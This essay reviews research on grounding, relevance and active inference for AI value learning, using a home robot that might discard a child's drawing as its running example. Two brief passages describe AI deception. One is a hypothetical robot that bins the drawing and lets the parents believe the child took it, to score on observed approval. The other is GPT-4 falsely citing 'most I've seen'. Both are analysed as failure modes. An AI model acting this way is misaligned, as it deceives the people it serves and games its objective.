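No model scored above about 0.37, while the estimated correlation between two separate groups of people is 0.97. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.26, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. In a second experiment with different words and categories, the best model scored about 0.36, compared with a human figure of 0.91. In the first experiment, the models gave too many verbal associations and too few inner states and emotions. Their answers also resembled one another's much more than they resembled people's.

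These figures probably overstate the gap. The human score compares one group of people with another, but each model's score comes from one model answering ten times. One person answering ten times would presumably also score lower than a group. Chlapanis and colleagues ran one small model 100 times and its score hardly changed, which rules out random noise as the main cause, but those runs still came from a single respondent. The first experiment also used English translations of words from a German study. Using a language model to sort the answers seems to have mattered less, since the average score changed by only about 0.01 when people sorted three models' answers instead.

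Neither the single respondent nor the translation explains why such different models resemble one another so closely, or why they mention feelings less than people do. The contrast with ratings is also hard to dismiss. When Chlapanis and colleagues asked for ratings on a named dimension, as in "I relate this word to emotion", the best model reached 0.76. They give the human figure as about 0.89 in one place and 0.78 in another, and the best model almost matched the lower figure.

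### Why rating and listing can come apart

One possible explanation is that the models lack the relevant information when they produce answers freely. To check this, Chlapanis and colleagues examined two smaller Gemma models with sparse autoencoders, which are secondary networks that break a model's internal activity into easier-to-interpret features. They measured these features just before the model listed a word's properties. For most dimensions, the best feature had a correlation of between 0.6 and 0.8 with human ratings. These figures are somewhat inflated because each is the best match among many candidates.

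The researchers then forced individual features to stay highly active while the model listed properties. Raising the feature for inner states increased answers about inner states by 9.4%, and raising the social feature increased social answers by 14.7%, so the features can affect what the model writes. Chlapanis and colleagues treat this only as a check that they labelled the features correctly, and some of the features also respond to unrelated words. Still, the results suggest that the information is present when the model answers but influences the answer less than it would in a person.

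The way models are trained may explain this. A model learns to produce likely text, and a likely list of properties of "justice" looks like a dictionary entry or an essay plan. People more often think of times they were treated unfairly. They seldom write down what they assume everyone feels, so even if a model has learned about those feelings, its training text may contain few examples where mentioning them is the natural next step. A rating prompt avoids this problem because it names the feeling.

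The fine-tuning experiment also shows that what a model learns for one kind of question may have little effect on how it answers another. Wu and colleagues trained one version of GPT-4o-mini on sensory knowledge in a question-and-answer format and then asked it for ratings. On 5 of the 11 dimensions, it did no better than before.

For value learning, the difference between rating and listing matters more than the remaining errors in ratings. Asking the home robot whether parents would mind losing their child's drawing is like asking for a rating, because the question mentions both the drawing and the parents' feelings. Asking it to plan how to clear the table is more like asking for a list. A model could answer the first question correctly and still produce a plan that never mentions the drawing. Nobody has shown that scores on abstract nouns predict such omissions, but the scores are a reason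 to test models on plans as well as on direct questions about values.

### Concepts from prediction alone

Some of the strongest evidence that text can teach human-like concepts comes from models trained without human feedback. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mainly studied a version of Llama 3 70B that Meta had trained only to predict text. In the basic task, the model read a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and had to supply the word. With 24 worked examples in the prompt, it gave exactly the expected word 89% of the time.

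The researchers then used the model's internal states just before it answered to predict human judgements. Across 52 scales, such as how fast various animals are, the median correlation between the predictions and people's ratings was 0.82. In another test, people had looked at three pictures and picked the odd one out. Distances between the model's internal states predicted their choice 52% of the time. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, and the researchers estimated that disagreements between people put the limit at about 68%. The model did worst when people had chosen by colour or texture. Its states also predicted brain activity in people looking at pictures, though they missed some detail in the areas that handle the early stages of vision.

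These findings conflict less with the grounding gap than they seem to. Xu, Zhang and colleagues mostly studied concrete objects and read the model's internal states directly, while the grounding gap concerns abstract words and what models write. Chlapanis and colleagues also found a smaller gap for concrete words, with scores of up to 0.53. Xu, Zhang and colleagues note that a model doesn't always use these internal states when it generates ordinary text. So a model may have a fairly human-like concept of a napkin but not use it when it writes plans for one.

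In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch to see how they come to connect a word with its surroundings. They used transcripts of conversations with young children that include notes on what was happening. They gave each word two unrelated codes, one for when it appeared in the notes and one for when somebody said it. They did not tell the model that the "book" in the scene had anything to do with the spoken word "book".

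They measured the connection by how much a matching scene helps the model predict the spoken word:

*G* = log [ *P*("book" | a book in the scene) / *P*("book" | a toy in the scene) ]

If the model gives the word a probability of 0.20 when the scene contains a book and 0.05 when it contains a toy, then *G* is log 4, or about 1.4 in natural logarithms. A *G* of zero means the scene makes no difference. The researchers averaged *G* over 100 nouns, with ten contexts for each noun and the other 99 nouns as mismatches. *G* rose steadily during training. At first it was higher for words whose two codes often occurred close together, but that relationship later weakened while *G* kept rising, so co-occurrence alone can't explain the rise.

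The researchers traced the effect to attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one position in a text to another. Some heads in the middle layers carried information from the object in the scene to the point where the model was about to predict its name. When they switched these heads off, the model predicted the names significantly worse. Switching off an equal number of other heads made almost no difference.

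This explains how a connection can form, but in the main experiment it connects words to other words, because someone had typed the notes about the scene. Wu, Ma and colleagues accept that one could describe it as symbols binding to other symbols, which is the same problem Harnad's dictionary learner has. In their second experiment, they replaced the notes with photographs and processed these with a vision network trained without text. A similar mechanism appeared, though the effect was smaller. These models learned from images and conversations without moving or touching anything, so this kind of connection between a word and a picture doesn't require a body.

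### What blind people know about colour

People blind from birth can learn a lot about what things look like. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Kim, Elli and Bedny tested 20 people blind from birth and two groups of sighted people. According to *Elephant or hippo* (2019), a news report in the optometry magazine OT, the participants ordered animals by size and height and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted people gave broadly similar answers.

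The same study also found differences between blind and sighted people. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that both groups judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. Researchers also disagree about where blind people's knowledge comes from. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) replied to Kim and colleagues, in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, that the way sighted people talk doesn't help blind people learn the typical colours of animals.

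Blind people can also know an object's colour without using that knowledge. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* recounts an earlier experiment in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences in Blind and Sighted* reports a similar pattern in a listing task, in which blind people mentioned fewer perceptual features of animals than sighted people did. This looks similar to the gap between rating and listing in language models. Nobody would conclude from these results that blind people don't understand what a fox is, so an unusual list is weak evidence that a model lacks a concept.

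The comparison between blind people and language models has limits because, as Harnad pointed out, blind people can build on their other senses. They also learn from far less text. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a model like GPT-3 trains on the equivalent of 20,000 years of human reading, so people must learn a great deal from sources other than text.

Models trained on text seem to lack, among other things, an understanding of what other people are trying to do. Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours various manufactured objects were likely to have. On average, a blind person's answers correlated with those of a sighted reference group at 0.59, compared with 0.72 for a sighted person's. GPT-4's answers correlated with both groups' at about 0.5. Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave higher numbers for objects that benefit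 from being colourful, such as fruit sweets, than for objects such as painkillers. Explaining an answer about instruction manuals, GPT-4 referred to "most I've seen", which can't have been true. A blind participant worked out what fairy-tale books look like from what children enjoy, explaining that the books are "usually geared toward children, and colors grab a kid's attention".

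## Why has relevance been thought to depend on having a body?

A home robot may have learned that parents treasure their children's drawings and still throw one away, because nothing makes it use that knowledge while it clears the table. Language models have a mild form of this problem when they rate feelings accurately on request but seldom mention them otherwise. AI researchers first encountered the problem in the 1960s, when they tried to make programs reason about the effects of actions.

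### What an action leaves unchanged

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), the computer scientists McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program that would decide what to do by proving in a formal language that a plan would achieve its goal. Such a program needs statements about what each action changes, and far more about what each action leaves unchanged.

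The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, an entry by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, has a small example. An object A is red and stands in the house. The program has two rules:

- After Paint(*x*, *c*), the colour of *x* is *c*.
- After Move(*x*, *p*), the position of *x* is *p*.

The program paints A blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that there is now a blue object in the garden, but the rules prove only that A is in the garden, because they don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour. To get the obvious answer, the programmer has to add two "frame axioms", one stating that moving an object doesn't change its colour and the other that painting it doesn't change its position. With *M* actions and *N* properties, this takes almost *M* × *N* axioms. A robot with 100 actions and 500 properties would need nearly 50,000, most of them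 stating something obvious, such as that opening a drawer doesn't change the colour of the cat.

Researchers wanted to replace all these axioms with one default, that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does. Classical logic can't express this, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If a program had concluded that A stayed blue, it couldn't withdraw that conclusion when given the information that someone had moved A into a pot of red paint. Logicians therefore developed systems that can withdraw conclusions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

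Philosophers had meanwhile borrowed the name for the broader problem of picking out what is relevant. In *Frame Problem*, Lormand (1998) regards their versions as only superficially related to the original. That seems fair as a matter of logic, but the default rule shows how one problem leads to the other. Suppose a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard and assumes everything else has stayed where it was. If a spoon was in the cup, the assumption is wrong, and the rule doesn't make the robot check for one.

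### Three robots and a bomb

In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the broader problem with three imaginary robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. It finds the battery on a wagon and pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is also on the wagon, and R1 knows this, but it never works out that the bomb will come along.

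Its designers build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before carrying it out. R1D1 proves that pulling the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes while R1D1 is proving that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels.

The designers then build R2D1, which labels each consequence as relevant or irrelevant. R2D1 sits outside the room, adding thousands of consequences to its list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off. The labels were supposed to save it from working through irrelevant consequences, but it has to deduce and inspect each one before it can label it. Dennett cites a related point by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. In a system based on classical logic, every added axiom permits further conclusions, so axioms about relevance remove none of the useless conclusions and add statements that they are useless.

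More knowledge wouldn't have saved these robots. Dennett supposes that R1D1 knew the exact probability of every effect of its actions, including a 0.999996 probability that the room would contain no live elephants and a 0.997 probability that the bomb would stay on the moving wagon. R1D1 would still have to find the probability about the bomb among all the others before the bomb went off.

People manage this all the time. In Dennett's example, making a turkey sandwich at midnight depends on facts such as mayonnaise not dissolving knives. Nobody thinks of these facts while making a sandwich, but anyone would be surprised to find the beer glass glued to the shelf. Dennett concludes that a robot needs to be "a system that genuinely ignores most of what it knows" while staying alert to the exceptions. The drawing on the napkin poses the same problem for the home robot as the bomb on the wagon.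 The robot might have every fact it needs about crayons, children and parents, and never connect them with throwing the napkin in the bin.

### Rules for when rules apply

One remedy is to store rules about what to consider. Minsky proposed describing typical situations, such as a birthday party, in structures he called frames, each listing the facts that normally matter there. A frame for clearing the table might list plates, leftovers and lit candles. But the robot also has to recognise which frame applies. A napkin covered in crayon might belong in a frame about dinner or one about children's belongings.

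The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been criticising AI on these grounds since the 1960s. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) argues that a program would need a further frame to recognise the situation, then another to recognise when that one applies, and so on without end. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, quotes an older example from Dreyfus. To identify two dots in a picture as eyes, a program has to recognise that it is looking at a face. To find the face, it has to separate features from shadows, which depends on recognising that the scene is one where faces are likely. It has to recognise the scene from the scene's own relevant features. Wheeler adds a difficulty from the philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson. A system can't judge whether a stored fact is relevant until it has retrieved the fact, but it needs that judgement to choose which facts to retrieve.

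Perhaps this asks too much, since people also overlook things and rely on shortcuts. Wheeler replies with a dilemma. If a shortcut applies only in certain contexts, the system needs a way to recognise those contexts, and the regress returns. If it applies everywhere, there is no reason to expect that what it excludes will be irrelevant. This argument works well against shortcuts that a programmer writes in advance, but less well against habits that evolution or practice has fitted to a creature's surroundings. A frog snaps at small dark moving patches without a rule for when to do so, and in a pond this gets it enough food. But such habits fail when the surroundings change, and people cope with far more changes than frogs do.

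### Dreyfus's answer

Dreyfus thought the regress showed that AI researchers were wrong to begin with neutral facts and then try to add significance to them. Minsky, for instance, expected that a few million facts about objects and their functions would give a machine common sense. Drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, Dreyfus replied that recording a hammer's function as hammering only adds another fact, and leaves out how hammers relate to nails, to building things and to the skill of using them. The same objection applies to labels for value. If engineers add the entry "treasured by parents" to the home robot's database, the robot has one more fact that it may fail to retrieve in time.

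According to Dreyfus, skilled people normally respond to the pull of a situation, which he calls a solicitation, rather than starting from neutral facts. Someone leaving a room is drawn out through the doorway, often without noticing the door. They don't identify a door, recall what doors are for and decide to use it.

Experience changes what a situation prompts a person to do. As people get to know a city, its streets come to look different to them. A particular corner looks like the way home, so they don't have to consult a stored list of facts about the streets. If a response turns out badly, the learner comes to distinguish situations that used to look alike. Dreyfus takes this feedback loop from the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who called it the intentional arc.

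Having a body limits which things can call for a response. Reynolds (2024), in *Framing the predictive mind*, quotes Dreyfus's argument that everything resembles everything else in indefinitely many ways, so trial and error needs something to narrow the possibilities. A body narrows them through its location, reach and limited range of movements. An animal doesn't have to work out from coordinates that a predator is close, or that a wide river between them makes it less dangerous. The body also has needs, so a response can feel as if it is making things better or worse. If this is right, a skilled person never has to search through neutral facts for the relevant ones, and the regress doesn't start.

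Dreyfus and his brother Stuart supported this view with studies of expertise. Beginners often follow explicit rules, but Reynolds reports that chess masters can still play well while doing another task, such as counting, that prevents them from thinking about their moves. This is good evidence that experts don't consciously sift through the facts, but it doesn't rule out unconscious sifting in their brains. Dennett compares philosophers who rely on introspection to people who explain how a magician saws a woman in half by saying that he only makes it look that way. Similarly, saying that the door solicits leaving describes how skilled action seems without explaining how a nervous system produces it. Dreyfus offered only a brief suggestion about that, based on the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's theory that past experience shapes a repertoire of patterns into which brain activity settles.

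### Robots without maps

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, built machines that came close to Dreyfus's picture. Earlier robots used their sensors to build an internal description of the room, planned from it and then moved. Brooks's robots instead kept checking their sensors and responded directly to what they detected, on the principle that the best model of the world is the world itself. Because they had no internal description to update when somebody moved a chair, they didn't need frame axioms.

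Dreyfus called this an important advance but thought it avoided the frame problem without solving it. The robots responded only to a few fixed features their designers had chosen, and they didn't learn. A table-clearing robot built this way might reliably steer its arm around glasses, but it would save the drawing only if someone had given it a drawing detector connected to its arm.

Dreyfus made a similar complaint about Pengi, a program by Phil Agre and David Chapman that played a video game about penguins kicking blocks of ice. Pengi represented objects by their role in the action, for example as a block close enough to kick. Dreyfus thought this resembled how people experience tools. But Pengi's programmers had decided in advance everything that could matter in the game, and a fixed rule determined each response.

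Brooks and Dennett later worked on Cog, a humanoid robot that was supposed to learn to speak, handle objects in a coordinated way and protect itself. Dreyfus says it achieved none of its goals, while Dennett told him that progress had been real but slow and blamed a shortage of graduate students. Cog is weak evidence about whether bodies matter, because many other things could have held it back, but it does suggest that a human shape contributes little by itself.

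Dreyfus thought that Brooks's robots lacked needs and a body like ours, and that nothing that happened to them was good or bad for them. In his view, living beings encounter a world organised by their needs, interests and physical abilities. A machine could therefore share people's sense of what is significant only if it resembled them in these ways.

Finding things significant for oneself may depend on having a body, but value learning mostly requires recognising what is significant to somebody else. A vet can notice that a horse is putting less weight on one leg, even though her body and needs differ from the horse's. The demand that a machine have a body like ours is therefore too strong. But the vet does have a body and has felt pain, so her example doesn't show that a machine with neither could do as well.

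### Mechanisms for relevance

Wheeler accepts much of Dreyfus's diagnosis but thinks it is incomplete until someone explains how a physical mechanism could work this way. He divides the frame problem into two parts, acting fluently within a context and adapting to new contexts that nobody can list in advance.

Wheeler relies on special-purpose connections between a creature and its surroundings to explain how it acts within a context. A female cricket's hearing, for example, is tuned to the song of males of her species. Other sounds have little effect on her steering, so she doesn't have to classify them as irrelevant. He 
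proposes a different mechanism for moving between contexts: systems in which many components continuously influence one another, so that the contribution of each depends on the others. A new context could then reorganise the whole system without a central rule for choosing. Such a system might adapt to anything, but the proposal doesn't explain why it would reorganise itself usefully.

Shanahan and the psychologist Bernard Baars made a more specific proposal in 2005, based on Baars's global workspace theory of the mind. In their account, many specialist processes work in parallel, each responding to what concerns its own area. The relevant contributions come together in a shared workspace, whose contents change from moment to moment. No central process has to search everything the system knows. In the home robot, one specialist might respond to breakable objects and another to signs that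 a child has made something, and the second could interrupt the clearing.

This design doesn't require a body, but it does need a specialist that responds to crayon on a napkin, and it doesn't explain where the right specialists come from. Other researchers look for the mechanism in active inference, the theory that agents perceive and act to keep their observations close to what they expect or prefer.

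### What language models changed

Dreyfus aimed the regress argument at programs that store facts and rules as separate statements. A language model's knowledge is instead spread across its parameters, and the model weighs the words of a prompt against one another according to patterns learned in training. It doesn't need a rule for choosing a rule, because training has already shaped how it responds to different contexts. In this respect it is closer to Dreyfus's skilled person than to R2D1. Reynolds notes that Dreyfus left open whether systems unlike the early rule-based programs could avoid the problem. If language models do avoid the regress, the claim that relevance requires a body has to rest on Dreyfus's other arguments.

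One of his early examples was that programs couldn't follow children's stories because they lacked a five-year-old's background knowledge. Language models now routinely answer questions about such stories. Oka (2025) ran a more direct test in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, giving 12 models, one of them in two versions, a prompt for each problem with no worked examples.

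For the frame problem, the model plays a city guide. The prompt lists ten things happening in the city, including a broken-down car, mimosa in bloom, free ice cream at a shopping mall, train delays and an apartment building that could collapse at any moment. The model has to state which of these affect a visitor's route to the library and which it can ignore. The prompt then adds that construction has closed the path near the café and that the visitor wants to take a train to a museum afterwards. For the grounding problem, the prompt describes an unknown object called a "kluben" that is warm, soft and elastic and absorbs light. The model has to invent a story about the kluben, imagine the kluben's emotions and explain how its properties fit together.

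Each model answered each prompt five times. ChatGPT 4o graded the answers on six criteria worth 10 points each, such as selecting relevant information and adapting to changes. The table gives the average scores out of 60.

| Model | Frame task | Grounding task |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 53.6 | 56.6 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 47.0 | 53.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 | 54.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | 48.4 |
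| Phi 3 | 28.0 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 27.8 | 50.2 |
| Other seven versions | 0–19 | 0–41 |

Oka concludes that some commercial models are beginning to give substantive answers to both problems. The scores don't justify a much stronger conclusion. The grader was one of the models being tested, so it marked its own answers, although Oka hid the models' names. Oka acknowledges that no people took the test or checked the marks. On the frame task, the grader gave 28 points to the ordinary version of Phi 3 and 19 to the compressed version, even though Oka describes their answers as superficially identical. That difference is as large as the one between Gemini and ChatGPT o3.

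The tasks are a bigger problem. A kluben doesn't exist, so writing fluently about one can't show that a model's words are connected to anything. The frame task lists ten candidates and asks which to ignore, but a system faces the frame problem when nobody has drawn up the list. Dreyfus made the same objection to the "micro-worlds" of early AI, in which programmers decided beforehand what could matter. Ten items are also few enough to examine one at a time, so even R2D1 could have checked them all before the bomb went off. Higher scores from the much stronger models released since would have the same limitation.

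### Learned or borrowed?

Everyday use provides better evidence than this benchmark. People give language models vague requests about unfamiliar situations, and the models often pick out considerations that the requests didn't mention. One interpretation is that relevance can be learned without a body. Dennett's "Cognitive Wheels" suggests how this might happen. Wheels are excellent for getting around, but almost no animal has them, and Dennett worried that AI might solve the frame problem with mechanisms that similarly reveal little about how people do it. A language model could be a cognitive wheel, in which case it would be a poor theory of human thought but might still save the drawing.

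On the other reading, models get their sense of relevance from people with bodies. The philosopher Jerry Fodor invented a property that shows how much they get this way. A particle is a "fridgeon" whenever Fodor's fridge is switched on, so switching on the fridge changes every particle in the universe. The assumption that most actions leave most things unchanged works only for a system that doesn't keep track of properties like this. Nobody has to teach a language model to ignore fridgeons, because nobody outside philosophy writes about them. Its training text consists of what people thought worth mentioning, and so does a prompt. Someone who types "there's a child's drawing on one of the napkins, should I throw it out?" has already done the hardest part, which is noticing that the drawing might matter.

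These readings are compatible, because a machine without a body can learn a sense of relevance that came originally from embodied people. This counts against the claim that the machine itself needs a body, but not against the claim that its sense of relevance had to start with people who have one. Dreyfus thought people also acquire much of their common sense by growing up in a culture, so learning it from others is not in itself a flaw. In value learning, people are the right source, because the robot is supposed to notice what matters to them.

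Borrowing relevance from text does limit what a model can be expected to notice, because text is least informative about things too obvious to write down and about the habits of one household. A robot at the table receives a camera image in which nobody has marked the drawing as worth mentioning. If its sense of relevance is borrowed, it should do noticeably worse with the image than with a typed description of the same table, but the difference should be small if it has learned to find relevance for itself. A body might help the robot do better with the image, but so might a year of video from the family's kitchen.

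### Could any algorithm do it?

In *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), Johannes Jaeger, Anna Riedl, John Vervaeke and colleagues argue that picking out what is relevant can't be an algorithm of any kind. An algorithm can solve only a well-defined problem, and a living being has to turn its situation into such a problem before it can apply any rules. They call this ability relevance realization and argue that no formal procedure can capture it completely. They attribute it to all organisms, from bacteria to humans, and trace it to the way living things maintain themselves. On this view, a home robot couldn't realize relevance even with excellent cameras and hands, because its body isn't alive.

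The weak step is inferring that an algorithm can only handle well-defined tasks because its computation is well defined. A language model's computation is well defined, since it takes in text and outputs probabilities for the next word. Yet by running that computation, it can respond to "make the table nice for Grandma", a request nobody has formalised, with a sensible list of things to do. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that people had already worked out what such requests call for when they wrote the training text. But that reply concerns where the ability came from, and doesn't show that an algorithm can't exercise it.

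Their conclusion also depends on the word "completely". Perhaps no program can reproduce everything an organism does to make sense of its surroundings. A weather forecast doesn't completely reproduce the atmosphere either, but people can still use it to decide when to take an umbrella. People also pick out what is relevant imperfectly. Someone carrying a piano upstairs, for example, may get halfway before noticing that it won't fit round the corner.

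Being alive also doesn't make something attend to what matters to people. A bacterium swims towards sugar because sugar matters to it. If relevance realization works as Jaeger and colleagues describe, giving a robot a living body would make some things matter to it, but these might not include things that matter to people, such as a child's drawing.

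## Can a generative model of the world tell a machine what matters?

Active inference is the theory that agents act to observe what they expect or prefer. It grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, a mathematical account of how brains and other systems maintain themselves. Some of its supporters hope that a single generative model can explain both what a creature perceives and what matters to it. A home robot that could predict family life well enough might then keep a child's drawing without being told to. But the formulas contain a separate term for preferences, so whether this hope holds depends largely on where those preferences come from.

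### Perception as reducing misfit

In active inference, a generative model connects observations, such as camera images, to hidden states that the agent can't observe directly. Suppose a robot's camera shows coloured lines on a napkin. The hidden state is whether they are a drawing or a sauce stain. Before looking, the robot puts the chance of a drawing at 25%. Its model gives a 90% chance of seeing such lines if they are a drawing and a 30% chance if they are a stain. The total probability of seeing the lines is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.45. Drawings account for half of that, so after looking, the robot should put the chance of a drawing at 50%.

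With thousands of unknowns, a machine can't do this calculation exactly. It can instead search for the belief with the lowest variational free energy, a measure of misfit. In simplified notation, the definition that de Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, gives to engineers is

*F* = KL[ *q*(*x*) ‖ *p*(*x* | *y*) ] − log *p*(*y*),

where *x* is the hidden state, *y* is the observation, *q* is what the agent currently believes and *p* is its generative model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ. The first term is therefore the distance between the robot's belief and the correct one. The second is surprise, which is large when the model gave the observation a low probability.

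If the robot ignores the lines and stays at 25%, the divergence is about 0.13 and the surprise about 0.80, so *F* is 0.93. If it moves to 50%, the divergence disappears and *F* falls to 0.80. No further change of belief can reduce *F*, but the robot could improve its model or act so that it sees something less surprising. The theory uses the second option to explain action.

### Choosing a plan

To choose between plans, the agent predicts what each would lead to and calculates its expected free energy. In de Vries's version, this is

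*G*(*u*) = KL[ *q*(*x* | *u*) ‖ *p̂*(*x*) ] + E[ H(*y* | *x*) ],

where *u* is a plan and *q*(*x* | *u*) gives the states the agent predicts if it follows that plan. The new ingredient is *p̂*(*x*), a distribution describing the states the agent prefers. The first term, called risk, measures how far the predicted future is from the preferred one. The second, called ambiguity, is the average uncertainty about what the agent would observe in each state. It is high for plans that leave the agent with uninformative observations. The agent favours plans with low *G*.

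Many versions of the theory define preferences over observations rather than over hidden states. One can then rewrite the same total as a preference part minus the information the agent expects to gain. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* calls these two aims pragmatic value and epistemic value.

Suppose the robot can either sweep everything on the dinner table into the bin or sort the napkins first. Each plan can end only with a bare table and the drawing lost, or with the drawing saved and some clutter left behind. The camera shows the result perfectly, so ambiguity is zero and it makes no difference whether the preferences are over states or observations.

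| Plan | Chance of bare table | Chance drawing is saved | Risk under preferences (0.9, 0.1) | Risk under preferences (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.15 |
| Sort | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.36 | 0 |

The figure of 1.36 comes from comparing the sorting plan's probabilities with the preference for a bare table: 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1). The robot favours sweeping under those preferences and sorting under the other set. Its predictions about napkins, bins and drawings are the same in both cases, so they could not have determined which plan was better.

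In de Vries's formulation, the agent turns these scores into probabilities of choosing each plan. If habit favours neither plan and the predictions follow the learned model, the robot gives sweeping a probability of about 80% under the first preferences and sorting a probability of about 76% under the second. A designer can have the robot always take the more probable plan or choose between the plans at random, weighted by these probabilities.

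Writing preferences as a distribution can also make a robot favour the worse plan. Suppose a designer wants the drawing saved and enters 0.8 for that outcome. A plan that saved it every time would have a risk of ln(1/0.8), or 0.22, while the sorting plan, which loses it one time in five, has a risk of zero. The robot would favour the sorting plan because it is matching the distribution rather than saving the drawing as often as possible. Entering 0.999 would fix this case, but the designer has to know that the number describes how often the outcome should happen, not how much anyone wants it.

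### Where the preferences come from

Active inference describes preferences as a kind of expectation. This makes sense for bodily needs. A human body has to stay near 37°C, so a model of a living person assigns high probability to that temperature. If the person gets cold, the cold counts as a surprise in the theory, and they can reduce it by putting on a coat. The idea sounds stranger outside such cases, since people often expect things they don't want, such as a tax bill.

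Critics asked why a creature that avoids surprise wouldn't find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing unexpected would happen. The usual reply is that animals also expect to be fed, so they would soon find the room surprising. That is reasonable, but the expectation of food comes from evolution, and an animal couldn't have acquired it by getting better at predicting the room.

A robot has no such history unless its designers imitate one. De Vries simply assumes that the agent has beliefs about the future that encode desired states. *Habits and goals in synergy* (2023), which models goal-directed behaviour with the same kind of mathematics, acknowledges that the programmer assigns the goal in its simulations, as in many other machine learning studies. It leaves open where the goals of humans and animals come from.

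*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* defines a world model as one that predicts how hidden states change without ranking them. It attributes the ranking in animals to circuits that monitor and predict the body's condition, so the ranking reflects the animal's own needs.

Even with this division, a world model can contain knowledge of what other people value. Parents are part of the world, and a model can predict how they react to a lost drawing. The review includes evidence that brains use map-like codes for such information. When macaques chose between pictures associated with different sizes and chances of reward, their neural activity resembled the pattern that grid cells produce during navigation. Researchers found a similar pattern in people reasoning about how competent and popular fictional characters were, though a person can place a character on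 the map as very popular without liking them.

A designer can use this knowledge by setting preferences over how people feel instead of over objects. Suppose the robot prefers the parents to approve of the result with probability 0.99. Its world model predicts approval 30% of the time if the drawing is lost and 90% of the time if it is saved. Sweeping then leads to approval 36% of the time, with a risk of about 2.30, while sorting leads to approval 78% of the time, with a risk of about 0.49. The robot sorts the napkins although nobody put drawings into its preferences, because the world model lets it work out from a general aim how to treat one particular napkin.

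It then matters whether the robot's preferences are about observations or hidden states. If it prefers to *observe* approval, it could score very well by binning the drawing and letting the parents believe the child took it upstairs. A preference over the hidden state, such as whether the parents would approve if they knew what had happened, rules this out in principle. But the robot needs a hidden state that corresponds to informed approval, and it has to predict that state correctly without ever observing it. A preference for what the parents say they approve of is much easier to build.

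### Understanding that comes from acting

Some of the people who developed these ideas think generative AI lacks more than a set of preferences. In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues accept that brains and systems such as language models both rely on generative models, but argue that they acquire them differently. An organism's model has to predict and control what the organism will sense as a result of its own actions, and those actions keep it alive. The organism continually tests its model by intervening in the world, which the researchers consider essential to genuine understanding.

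The philosopher Andy Clark, who worked on that paper, argues in a magazine article, *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind* (2024), that acting helps a creature separate causes from correlations. He nearly always sees his cat and his furniture together, but neither causes the other to appear. Treading on the cat's tail does cause wailing and scratching. A language model has only descriptions of such events, which Clark calls a "verbal fossil trail". He compares the model to someone who has a library describing every past experiment but cannot run a new one.

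The comparison is fair, but it also suggests that a passive learner could know a great deal about causes, because many of the experiments it had read about would have separated causes from correlations. It would struggle only when it needed an experiment that nobody had done. The table-clearing robot often needs one, because nobody has written about what this particular family does with its napkins. Trying things out would help, provided the robot doesn't have to lose several drawings to learn that the parents mind.

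Clark's example of machines that already intervene is less encouraging. Algorithms for online advertising and political campaigning send out messages, measure how buyers and voters respond, and adjust what they send next. He suggests that more powerful systems that learned from their actions in this way would come closer to a human grasp of the world. But an advertising algorithm may learn, by acting on people, which messages make them anxious enough to buy something. It will then use this causal knowledge to sell more.

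Clark thinks that a closed action loop alone would still not give a machine a stake in the outcome. Human experience depends partly on predictions about the body's own state, such as thirst, and these matter in a special way because they keep the person alive. He doesn't rule out machines with a survival instinct, but on his account, evidence that a machine has the loop doesn't show that it has such a stake.

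*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, which shares two authors with *Generating meaning*, is more cautious than that paper about what passive training can't do. It says it is unclear whether mostly passive training will run into fundamental limits, and that active and passive learners may arrive at similar representations of some things, such as space. Its case for the biological route is stronger on social matters. In humans, care for others and reliable adherence to ethical limits depend on the systems for feeling and attachment, and engineers might not be able to add these late in development. The review leaves this question open, and its evidence about how humans are built doesn't establish that there is no other way.

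### How passive are language models?

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, reply to *Generating meaning*. They think the passivity of language models is mostly a matter of degree. A model's text affects the world when people carry out a plan it suggested, when other software runs on its answers, or when someone posts its words on a web page. Some of these effects show up in text that later models train on.

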